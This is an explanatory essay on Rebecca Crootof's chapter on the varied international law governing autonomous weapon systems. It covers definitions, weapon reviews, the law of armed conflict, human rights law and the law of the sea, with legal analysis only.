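# Rebecca Crootof's "The Varied Law of Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2015): finding the law that applies to an autonomous weapon

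## What the chapter is and which weapons it covers

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can carry out some or all of its tasks without a person operating it. Armed forces already use several, including a small aircraft that circles until it finds an enemy radar to destroy, and a sea mine that launches a torpedo when a ship passes. Lawyers who write about such weapons have mostly asked whether they can comply with the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the rules on how the parties to a war may fight. *The Varied Law of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Crootof, 2015) argues that the law of armed conflict is only part of the law a state has to consider. Human rights law, the law of the sea, space law and the rules on state responsibility may also apply. Nearly any area of international law might apply, depending on what the weapon consists of and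 where and how a state uses it.

Rebecca Crootof was a doctoral student in law at Yale and a resident fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project when she wrote the chapter. It is the fifth of thirteen in *Autonomous Systems*, a book for defence policymakers edited by Williams and Scharre. The book grew out of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign of 2013–14, a joint programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. Allied Command Transformation, a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, led the campaign's work on autonomous systems. Some of the book's authors had taken part in the campaign, and others were new. According to a notice at the front, the authors are responsible for their own chapters, and the book does not represent an official NATO view. The contributors disagree on basics, mostly because they use different definitions. In the preface, Brigadier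 General Henrik Sommer concludes from the first two chapters that "truly autonomous systems do not exist", whereas Crootof writes about weapons that states already field.

Crootof's thesis had a precedent in the project's policy guidance, *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, where Kuptel and Williams (2014) wrote that "virtually any branch of international law may become relevant" once a state uses a machine instead of people to perform a legal duty. In her first footnote, Crootof quotes a nearly identical sentence from the project's longer report. The guidance mainly covered the law of armed conflict, human rights law and questions of responsibility. Crootof went further and named particular treaties and articles, from the law of the sea to telecommunications.

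Crootof gives brief, preliminary reviews of a few areas of law, not a complete list, because how an area of law applies to a weapon depends on the facts of the weapon and its use. She also points out that the drafters of these older rules did not have autonomous weapons in mind. The rules therefore apply only where a weapon operates in the field they regulate or makes use of it. A state reviewing a new weapon's legality can use the chapter to identify areas of law to check, but must still do the analysis itself.

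The chapter has received little attention. By June 2026 its page on SSRN, a repository of academic papers, showed 852 downloads, and it seems to have drawn no extended critique. Scholars far more often cite its long companion article, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), which concerns definitions and the case for a ban. Sari (2026), for example, cites the article in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets.

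### Treaties, custom and conflicts between them

International law has no legislature. Crootof works with its two main sources, treaties and customary international law, and they bind states in different ways.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that have consented to it. A customary rule exists when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits them to do so. It then binds every state, except that a state that steadily contested the rule while it was forming may be exempt. The bar for such a persistent objector is high, and a state that objects only after the rule has become law is too late. Customary rules can also form quickly. Crootof cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1969 that the passage of only a short time does not necessarily prevent a new rule from emerging. What states do with new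 weapons now may therefore become law within years.

Treaties and customary law often overlap. A treaty may codify a customary rule, a treaty provision may become custom that binds states outside the treaty, and one source may fill gaps in the other. When they conflict, the more specific rule usually prevails, or the later one if both are equally specific. So between the parties to a treaty, its detailed provisions on one kind of mine would usually override a general customary rule about attacks.

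In 2015 no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapon systems, and Crootof judged that state practice had not yet established customary law on them. The only rules that applied to them were ones states had made for other things. Which of those rules apply depends first on the type of weapon.

### Three definitions and five weapons

Crootof took her definition from the NATO-led project. "Autonomous functioning" is the ability of a system, platform or piece of software to "complete a task without human intervention", through behaviour that results from its programming interacting with its surroundings. A weapon system is one or more weapons together with the equipment, personnel and other things "required for self-sufficiency". Any weapon system that employs autonomous functioning is therefore an autonomous weapon system. She excludes only automated systems, which also need no human intervention,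 but they run on "a fixed set of inputs, rules, and outputs" and their behaviour is deterministic and largely predictable.

The definition covers a weapon that completes any task without human intervention. A vehicle that steers itself along a border therefore qualifies, even if a distant soldier aims and fires its gun. Kuptel and Williams anticipated this difficulty. They defined autonomous *functioning* and advised against defining autonomous *systems*, because a machine may have millions of functions, any of which might run by itself, and because the label draws attention away from how much control people keep. Crootof still applied their wording to the whole weapon.

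In a footnote, Crootof gives two narrower definitions that specify the task. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. Crootof's own definition, from the companion article, requires a weapon to be "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints".

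In that article Crootof calls the American definition the best then available but objects to the directive's separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons. These engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the directive includes some homing missiles even though they lock on to a target after launch. She argues that this blurs the line between the two categories, because every autonomous weapon works within limits that people set beforehand. She instead distinguishes them by whether a person must take some positive step towards a specific target. She illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner that its owner can either point at a particular stain or leave to find the dirt in a room for itself.

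The chapter's five examples come out as follows.

| Weapon | Chapter | US directive, 2012 | Companion article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-M, a Russian armed ground robot | Autonomous | Autonomous if it can choose its own targets | Presumably autonomous |
| Guardium, an Israeli border patrol vehicle | Autonomous | Autonomous only if it can also choose and attack targets | Possibly autonomous |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
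| Encapsulated torpedo mine, in Russian and Chinese use | Autonomous | Fits the wording, but the directive does not cover mines | Autonomous |
| Tripwire landmine | Automated, so excluded | Unclear on the wording, and the directive does not cover mines | Automated, so excluded |

The answer is clear and the same throughout only for the Harpy. Whoever launches it knows that any radars it hits will match its programmed parameters, but not which radars those will be.

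The chapter's definition is much wider than the other two. On the evidence Crootof gives, it plainly covers Guardium, which the other two definitions may not. She includes the vehicle in the chapter because it can operate by itself, "both driving itself and responding to obstacles and events". She is more careful in the companion article, where she writes that Guardium appears to run in a semi-autonomous mode, though it may be able to select and attack targets alone. She also cites a press report that it probably responds to an event by alerting a command centre before anyone fires. The evidence on Platform-M is also thin. Crootof relies on a press description of "automatic or semiautomatic" control, which she takes to mean that it has an autonomous mode.

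Classifying the mines raises a different problem. The chapter treats the tripwire mine as automated and the torpedo mine as autonomous, yet something passing by sets off both, and the person who lays either one doesn't know what it will hit. The torpedo has to find its ship after release, which is a real difference but one of degree. Crootof concedes as much in the companion article. She writes that an ordinary landmine reacts to a tug or to pressure, while an autonomous one would process the signal, perhaps to tell a child from a tank, and then reach a conclusion about whether to explode. She accepts that critics could call this line arbitrary "with some justification" and that the difficulty might even be a reason to drop the requirement of "conclusions". She keeps it because she thinks even minimal analysis sets a weapon apart from one that merely reacts.

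It is unclear whether the distinction between automated and autonomous weapons holds. A mechanical fuse that triggers only under a vehicle's weight also spares the child, without any analysis. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that Crootof classes as autonomous, identifies threats by checking whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed falls within a certain range. Those look much like fixed inputs and rules. Predictability does not settle the matter either, because the chapter makes it part of the definition of "automated", while a footnote in the companion article calls it irrelevant to whether a weapon is autonomous. A reviewer assessing a borderline mine would do better to record what it senses and how it responds than to rely on the label.

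Crootof argues that a weapon can be autonomous even if a human must approve its use. It falls outside the category only if the operator has time to assess the target, its military importance and the likely incidental harm. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, recommends a response and waits for an operator's approval, but the operator has only seconds to give it. Crootof's chart of weapon types therefore lists Iron Dome as autonomous, although it would be semi-autonomous if the only test were whether a human must act before it fires.

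### The description that states agreed in 2026

States now also have a shared description of autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, the group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, adopted a report that includes the description. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The wording was still unsettled in the final week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a paper dated 31 August with the Chair's new suggestions on this one paragraph.

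In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the resulting definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able, without a human operator stepping in, to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

This definition is much closer to the one in Crootof's companion article than to the one in her chapter. It specifies the task, so it excludes a Guardium that only drives itself, and it depends on capability. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "can identify, select, and engage"; the final text has "is capable of". Crootof made the same change to the American wording in 2015 so that nobody would read it as excluding supervised weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair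 put on record that only what a weapon is capable of doing matters, not the purpose of its design or its primary function. If Guardium or Platform-M can select and attack people unaided, the definition covers it even if its owner never uses it that way.

The Chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel setting a category and leaving the system to find targets within it. A weapon used in the second way can still fit the description. The Harpy is used this way. Its targets are radars, but an attack on a crewed radar can kill, and on the Chair's reading that capability is enough. The torpedo mine seems to fit as well. The tripwire mine is still hard to classify, because the description has no separate class of "automated" weapons and a reader has to decide whether a tripwire "identifies" and "selects" anyone.

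Both of Crootof's definitions include non-lethal weapons, such as an autonomous device that jams enemy electronics. The 2026 description is narrower in this respect because it excludes a jammer that cannot kill.

The newer draft's definition may be wider in another respect. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari reads as parts that the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chapter's phrase "required for self-sufficiency" has much the same effect. The newer draft requires only that components operate together, which is a looser test. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, the parts that make up the "weapon system" could change from one attack to the next. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old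 one, but Sari doubts this and warns that states may have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

The chapter's definition remains useful to a reviewer alongside the 2026 description. When Türkiye joined the consensus, it recorded its understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. Crootof wrote that a definition depends on its purpose and that other areas of law might need different ones. Her definition in the companion article serves a debate about machines that kill. The chapter looks for every rule that might apply, and the wide definition suits that purpose better than its critics in the project might have expected, because rules on navigation or radio interference can apply to an armed vehicle that steers itself, whoever fires the gun. The reviewer needs to know which tasks the weapon performs alone and whether they include choosing and attacking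 targets. The second answer determines how hard the questions about the use of force will be.

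## Reviewing the weapon under the law of armed conflict and human rights law

Once a state knows which tasks a weapon performs alone, it has to decide whether it may lawfully use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of that wording, a reviewer may find a weapon lawful at sea but unlawful in a town, and the state can restrict its use accordingly. Article 36 also extends the review to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state, so the review includes the rules Crootof gathers from outside the law of armed conflict.

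Crootof counted 173 parties to the Protocol in 2015. The United States is not one of them. She reports an argument that customary law requires every state to review its weapons, because custom already forbids all states to use certain kinds of weapon and each must check that it is not fielding one. This is a good reason to conduct a review, but a ban on using a weapon does not by itself create a duty to review it. Crootof also observes that many weapon-producing states outside the Protocol accept such a duty, which is better evidence. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, was still cautious on the point in January 2026, when it told the CCW experts that reviews are a legal obligation for "many states".

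Crootof advises states to review a weapon at every stage of its development and again before they deploy it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, goes further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), calling for a new review whenever a weapon's functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or attacks targets. Machine-learning software may change in this way after the first review.

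### The two design tests

A new weapon must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to fighters that serves no military purpose. Crootof gives a poisoned bullet as an example of a weapon that fails this test. Autonomy has little bearing on the test because, as Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop*, it concerns the weapon's effect on the person it hits, not how the weapon found that person. An autonomous aircraft would fail if it carried, for example, a bomb designed to leave fragments that surgeons struggle to locate.

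A weapon must also not be indiscriminate by nature. It fails this test if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects. Biological weapons are the standard example, because infections spread to civilians whatever the intended target. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, add the example of an autonomous program that attacks computer infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians, using malware likely to spread through civilian networks and cause injury or physical damage.

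Lawyers disagree about how badly a weapon must perform to fail legal review. Iraq's Scud missiles of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore consider the Scud a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully. They would call a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if, given its intended use, a state could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. The ICRC instead requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in *all* its normal or expected circumstances.

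Suppose an army wants a ground robot for both deserts and towns, and the robot cannot tell soldiers from civilians. On the first view, the robot passes review because it can be used lawfully in the desert, although the army may not send it into a town. On the ICRC's view, it fails until the army drops its plan to use it in towns. The two views agree when a weapon has only one purpose, since Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel weapon meant for cities is indiscriminate by nature unless it can recognise civilians. The result of a review therefore depends largely on how precisely the state describes the intended use.

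The ICRC also applies this test to software. It thinks weapons that keep learning after launch would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and it regards using a system whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing". Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) similarly conclude in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that using a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

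The requirement that users be able to *explain* a system is harder to derive from a rule about aim and effects. Gunners cannot predict where each unguided shell will land, but they know how widely the shells scatter and can choose targets accordingly. A reviewer could treat an opaque but well-tested system the same way if the tests resembled the battlefield and the software did not change afterwards.

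### Treaties on particular weapons

Crootof's chapter gives these general tests but does not go through the treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons. Those treaties apply to an autonomous weapon as they do to any other.

| Treaty | What to check |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Whether the weapon uses a biological or chemical agent |
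| CCW Protocol I (1980) | Whether it injures mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| CCW Protocol III (1980) | Whether its main purpose is to burn, and whether the state would use it among civilians |
| CCW Protocol IV (1995) | Whether it includes a laser designed to blind people permanently |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) | For mines and booby traps: fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stay active |
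| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Whether a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off a mine |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | How many submunitions it releases and whether each finds a single target object |

The bans on biological and chemical weapons are also customary law. The United States has joined neither the 1997 convention nor the 2008 one.

The last two treaties treat autonomy differently. The 1997 convention applies the same test to automated and autonomous mines. It would ban Crootof's imagined mine, which can tell a child from a tank, if its makers designed it to explode at people, but not if they designed it to explode only at vehicles. Under the 2008 convention, autonomy can help to make a weapon lawful, because a weapon falls outside the ban only if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten submunitions and each can detect and attack a single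 object by itself.

### The rules for each attack

A state must still follow the rules on individual attacks each time it uses a weapon that has passed the review. One of these rules, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, civilian objects, and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one quantity into the other, so Crootof writes that commanders have a good deal of discretion under a "reasonable commander" standard. She takes the standard from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges considered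 whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Compliance depends on the expectation before the attack, not on the result. Schmitt and Thurnher write that an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen has complied if five would not have been excessive.

With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have to form that expectation hours before the strike, without knowing the target. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that any strike the weapon might make while it is active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. Views differ on whether a whole mission could instead count as one attack.

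If a commander launches several radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy as part of one assault on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the value of destroying each radar includes its contribution to the whole assault. A commander who instead leaves a weapon to search for unrelated targets must justify each possible strike separately.

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that programmers could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think a limit of one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank did not justify even one death, the commander would not use the weapon. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2012 that no robot could reproduce the judgement proportionality requires. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that for now people will still make the decision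 when they program and launch the weapon. But a fixed limit can go out of date because, by their own account, a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far from the front. Either the limit must be very low or someone must be able to change it during the mission.

An attacker must also take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances. These include verifying the target, choosing the weapon likely to cause the least civilian harm and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher consider the choice of weapon the most important of these. They argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. But they also argue that banning an autonomous weapon would put civilians at greater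 risk where it has better sensors. The ICRC agrees that the rule may require a different weapon. It adds that a commander cannot use the weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to stop an unlawful attack if a slower weapon would have allowed someone to intervene.

### Whether autonomy makes a weapon unlawful in itself

Crootof accepts that autonomous weapons generally cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but concludes that such a weapon may still comply with the law of armed conflict where there are almost no civilians to hit. Her example is the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Schmitt and Thurnher cite tanks in remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. They add that the weapon must be unable to leave the area, and arguably must stop after a set time, since few places stay empty of civilians.

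The share of flagged people who are civilians depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor flags 95% of fighters and mistakenly flags 5% of civilians. In a crowd of 1,000 people that includes 10 fighters, it will flag on average 9.5 fighters and 49.5 civilians, so about 84% of the people flagged will be civilians. If 990 of the 1,000 are fighters, it will flag on average 940.5 fighters and 0.5 civilians, so only about 0.05% of the people flagged will be civilians. If 50 are fighters, a flagged person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's accuracy figures until the state says where it will use the weapon.

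Accuracy alone does not determine whether using the weapon is lawful either. If 100 of the 990 fighters were wounded or surrendering, the sensor would flag 95 of them, and its makers would count those as successes even though the law protects them. Even a very small expected number of civilian deaths may be excessive if the attack achieves nothing. The commander must also still choose a less harmful weapon if one is feasible.

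The ICRC's main objection concerns these protected fighters. A soldier may signal surrender in many ways, and even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to fire it. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

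The ICRC has a similar worry about objects that are military targets only because of how the enemy is using them. A submarine's signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, but a truck carrying soldiers looks the same as one carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law may not hold machines to a higher standard than people, who also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Critics also say that robots lack compassion. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that human emotions have led people to commit massacres as well as to show mercy.

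These are good answers to the claim that machines are bound to be less accurate than people, but they do not solve the problem of surrender. Deserts and closed military zones have few civilians, but there are wounded and surrendering soldiers wherever there is fighting. The argument that autonomous weapons can be used in such places is therefore much stronger for weapons that attack missiles, radars or ships. According to the ICRC, states now mostly use autonomous weapons against targets of this kind. The sentry guns in Korea detect people, so a reviewer would have to establish whether they can recognise a surrender.

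The ICRC does not claim, however, that existing law already bans every autonomous weapon. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding to the group's draft text a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by their human targets and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature. It described such provisions as additional to existing law. In its January statement, Human Rights Watch likewise said the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for new bans on weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control. Both requests are compatible with Crootof's reading of the law as it stood, though the ICRC also thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants.

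Boulanin and colleagues identify a deeper disagreement about what the law of armed conflict regulates. Some states and experts think it regulates only effects, so any mixture of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make certain judgements, so even an error-free weapon could be unlawful. Crootof's argument about empty places addresses the first view, but she also expects commanders to assess proportionality and to understand both the weapon and its surroundings. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise leave the decision to launch with a person. The remaining dispute is about how far in advance, and over how large an area, a person's judgement can still count as a judgement about a particular attack. A state can reduce that uncertainty by limiting the weapon's area, running time, types of target and number of strikes.

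### Human rights law in policing, counter-terrorism and war

Human rights law can impose stricter limits on force than the law of armed conflict. Crootof counts well over 100 human rights treaties. She considers three situations in which they might apply to an autonomous weapon: domestic policing, operations that use force short of armed conflict, and armed conflict.

Policing is the simplest case because the law of armed conflict does not apply. A state's own law, the human rights treaties it has ratified and customary human rights law govern its use of force. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as permitting intentional killing only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Police may not, for example, shoot an escaping suspect who endangers nobody.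 The same limits apply to soldiers on policing duty.

A weapon that fires whenever its sensors match a profile could hardly make that assessment. The ICRC says in its August working paper that police use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons is likely to be incompatible with human rights law. Less-lethal weapons do not entirely avoid the problem, because the Human Rights Committee wants states to restrict them to trained officials and to situations where milder measures have failed or clearly would fail.

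When a state carries out a counter-terrorism strike abroad that is not part of an armed conflict, its human rights treaties may not apply there at all. Crootof sees a growing consensus that they do apply wherever the state has "effective control" over a region or an individual. A state clearly has such control over a town it occupies or a prisoner it holds, but it is much less clear that it controls a person merely because its aircraft can kill that person. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a wider view and expects states to ensure that activities on their own territory respect the right to life of people abroad if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. Launching an armed aircraft from home would seem to qualify. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states.

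In armed conflict, the law of armed conflict and human rights law may both apply and may give different answers. In an earlier article, *Which Law Governs During Armed Conflict?*, Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues describe three models. Under displacement, the law of armed conflict completely replaces human rights law. Under complementarity, both apply and lawyers interpret each in the light of the other. Conflict resolution does the same but adds a rule for deciding which law prevails if lawyers cannot credibly reconcile the two. Hathaway and her colleagues prefer conflict resolution. In her chapter, Crootof presents all three models and leaves the choice to states.

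In an imaginary wartime strike, an army controls a district of enemy territory, and its autonomous aircraft finds an enemy soldier walking alone with a rifle. No civilians are nearby, the soldier threatens nobody at that moment, and a patrol could safely make an arrest.

If the law of armed conflict displaces human rights law, the strike is generally lawful, because an enemy soldier who has not surrendered is a legitimate target. Some lawyers think even the law of armed conflict requires capture in such a case, but that is contested.

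Complementarity can support either conclusion. The Covenant forbids "arbitrary" killing, so the strike is lawful if a killing that complies with the law of armed conflict is not arbitrary. But a lawyer could also read military necessity in light of human rights law and conclude that the patrol must make the arrest.

If the law of armed conflict and human rights law still conflict, the third model must apply its rule for deciding which prevails. If that rule favours the more specific law, the army will argue that this is the law of armed conflict, which was written for war, while its critics will argue that human rights rules on policing fit a district the army already controls. The model supplies a procedure, but the result depends on the rule and on how lawyers characterise the situation.

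A target profile built from shape, heat and movement contains no information about whether a patrol is close enough to make an arrest. If the army has to make the arrest, it would need to have a person approve each strike or keep the aircraft out of districts the army controls.

The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the view that the law of armed conflict displaces the right to life, which it says states may not suspend even in armed conflict. It generally regards lethal force that complies with the law of armed conflict as not arbitrary, so the imaginary strike would probably be lawful on its approach. But it thinks autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions, and that states should not develop and operate them unless they have established that using them respects the right to life.

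Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and remedy, in peace and in war. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at a UN meeting in May 2025, Algeria said these weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life", and El Salvador and Ireland expressed similar concern. The report's conclusion is much broader than the Committee's, which does not rule out a weapon that a state can show to be compatible with the right to life. The case against police use is also stronger than the case against every use in war, where a weapon may target an incoming missile rather than a person.

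Crootof advises states to decide, before they deploy a weapon, what treaty obligations they have abroad and how the law of armed conflict relates to human rights law. Prohibitions such as those on genocide and torture apply whatever they decide. For a border robot like Guardium, the advice means preparing separate rules for peacetime patrols and for war, and deciding who has the authority to switch between them.

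## Adding the law of the sea, space, aviation and telecommunications

A weapon that complies with the rules on force can still break rules about where it operates or what equipment it uses. An armed boat may violate a coastal state's rights without firing, and the owner of a satellite may be liable if it falls to Earth.

Crootof expects the sea and outer space to attract autonomous weapons because few civilians are there. The US Navy has had automatic defensive guns on its warships since the late 1970s, but a land version followed only in 2005. Navies are now building crewless vessels. In *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts 60 development programmes in 17 countries.

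### Passage through foreign waters

A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, a belt up to 12 nautical miles wide. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through it. They must keep moving and must not harm the coastal state's "peace, good order or security". As Crootof notes, many of the convention's provisions are also customary law, so they bind states that are not parties to it, such as the United States.

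Article 19 lists twelve activities that make passage non-innocent. Crootof quotes four of them: threats or uses of force, collecting information against the coastal state's security, propaganda, and interfering with its communications. She marks her omissions, but they include the entries most likely to affect an armed uncrewed vessel: practising with weapons, and launching, landing or taking on board any aircraft or military device. A vessel that sends up even a small unarmed camera drone therefore loses its right of passage.

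A less obvious problem is that a self-steering vessel must constantly observe its surroundings, and Article 19 covers acts "aimed at" collecting information, as well as research and surveys. Using radar to avoid a ferry should be fine, but recording a naval base and sending the data home probably wouldn't be, so a reviewer should check what the vessel stores and transmits.

Crootof does not mention Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag in a foreign territorial sea. An underwater weapon that cannot do both has no right of innocent passage.

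Crootof calls the activities in Article 19 "prohibited", but their main effect is to remove the ship's right of passage. The coastal state may then take the "necessary steps" to prevent the passage. In their joint handbook for naval commanders, the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard maintain that UNCLOS does not itself prohibit non-innocent passage (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022). They accept that a coastal state may use force where necessary, but expect it first to explain its objection and give the ship a chance to respond. An uncrewed vessel therefore needs some way to receive a warning and answer it.

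The rules are less strict in straits used for international navigation, where ships and aircraft usually have a right of transit passage. They must still not threaten or use force against the bordering states and, as Crootof points out, they need permission for research or surveys. But they may do what is a normal part of continuous transit, which for some naval ships includes launching aircraft. The same launch may therefore be lawful in a strait but end a ship's right of passage elsewhere along the coast.

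### Whether a vessel without a crew can be a warship

Crootof writes that future autonomous weapon systems "may themselves be warships" and describes the rights they would gain. The main obstacle to that status is the legal definition of a warship, which she refers to only in a footnote. Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

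The U.S. Marine Corps handbook says that neither the officer nor the crew has to be on board. Under the *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare from the U.S. Naval War College, even a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" can have a commander and crew ashore or on another ship, as James Kraska, one of the manual's authors, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). But the manual classifies as weapons the expendable, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine have used.

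*From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, argues that a warship must have a crew physically on board. It accepts that an officer can command a vessel remotely, but not that a crew can man one remotely. It would classify armed uncrewed craft as weapons, comparable to mines and torpedoes. It also reports that Australia classifies remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships, and finds no public evidence that Ukraine has registered its sea drones as ships. An earlier article, *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, describes it as uncertain whether such craft are ships.

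Although the word "manned" supports the stricter view, the purpose of the rule supports the American one. According to Marine Technology News, the drafters assumed that ships would have crews and wanted to ensure that states controlled them. They were responding to privateering, in which private ships fought for a state. Operators at a naval base are under state control. The UK Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords in 2021 that it also favoured reading the definition in the light of new technology.

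This argument is weaker for a vessel that nobody supervises. *From technology to law* objects that software cannot be a commissioned officer, while the Newport Manual looks for an officer outside the software. In effect, they disagree about whether a person who cannot intervene still commands the ship. A state that wants its vessel to count as a warship would be safer if a named officer could redirect it.

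In peacetime, less depends on warship status than the chapter suggests. The right of innocent passage belongs to ships in general, and *Military Uses of the Sea* infers that warships have it too, because the convention's rules on misconduct by warships during passage would otherwise be pointless. States may authorise clearly marked government ships other than warships to seize pirates or carry out hot pursuit. The flag state's responsibility under Article 31 covers any government ship on non-commercial service, so a state cannot escape it by denying that its vessel is a warship.

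Crootof also overstates two of the privileges. The "complete immunity" that she takes from Article 95 applies on the high seas. In the territorial sea, a coastal state may order a warship to leave if the ship breaks local rules on passage and ignores a request to comply. Although Article 236 exempts warships from the convention's environmental provisions, it requires states to ensure that their warships comply as far as is reasonable and practicable.

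Whether the craft is a *ship* matters more, because a craft that is only a weapon has no right of passage. UNCLOS does not define "ship". RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, sees a difficulty for uncrewed craft in Article 94, which sets duties for crewing ships. *From technology to law* considers that a craft can be a ship without a crew, and the American handbook gives properly flagged uncrewed ships full rights of passage.

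### The law of the sea in wartime

Warship status matters much more in war, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights such as enforcing a blockade or stopping and capturing merchant ships. A state may still attack with a sea drone that is not a warship, as it may with a torpedo, but the drone could not lawfully enforce a blockade by itself.

UNCLOS still applies during war. Seta (2025), in *UNCLOS during Armed Conflict*, infers this from the treaty's subject matter, because states generally expect treaties of this kind to survive a conflict. But if a provision of UNCLOS conflicts with the law of naval warfare, the law of naval warfare prevails because it is more specific. For example, UNCLOS normally forbids a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, but a state at war may do so to check whether the ship belongs to the enemy.

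Article 88, which Crootof quotes, reserves the high seas for "peaceful purposes", but this does not rule out naval war there. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) allows hostilities on the high seas and in the territorial seas of the warring states, but not in those of neutral states. A belligerent may not lay mines in neutral waters or launch attacks from them. Its ships may pass through if the neutral state permits, normally for no more than 24 hours. The right of transit passage through neutral straits continues in wartime, and the neutral state may not suspend it.

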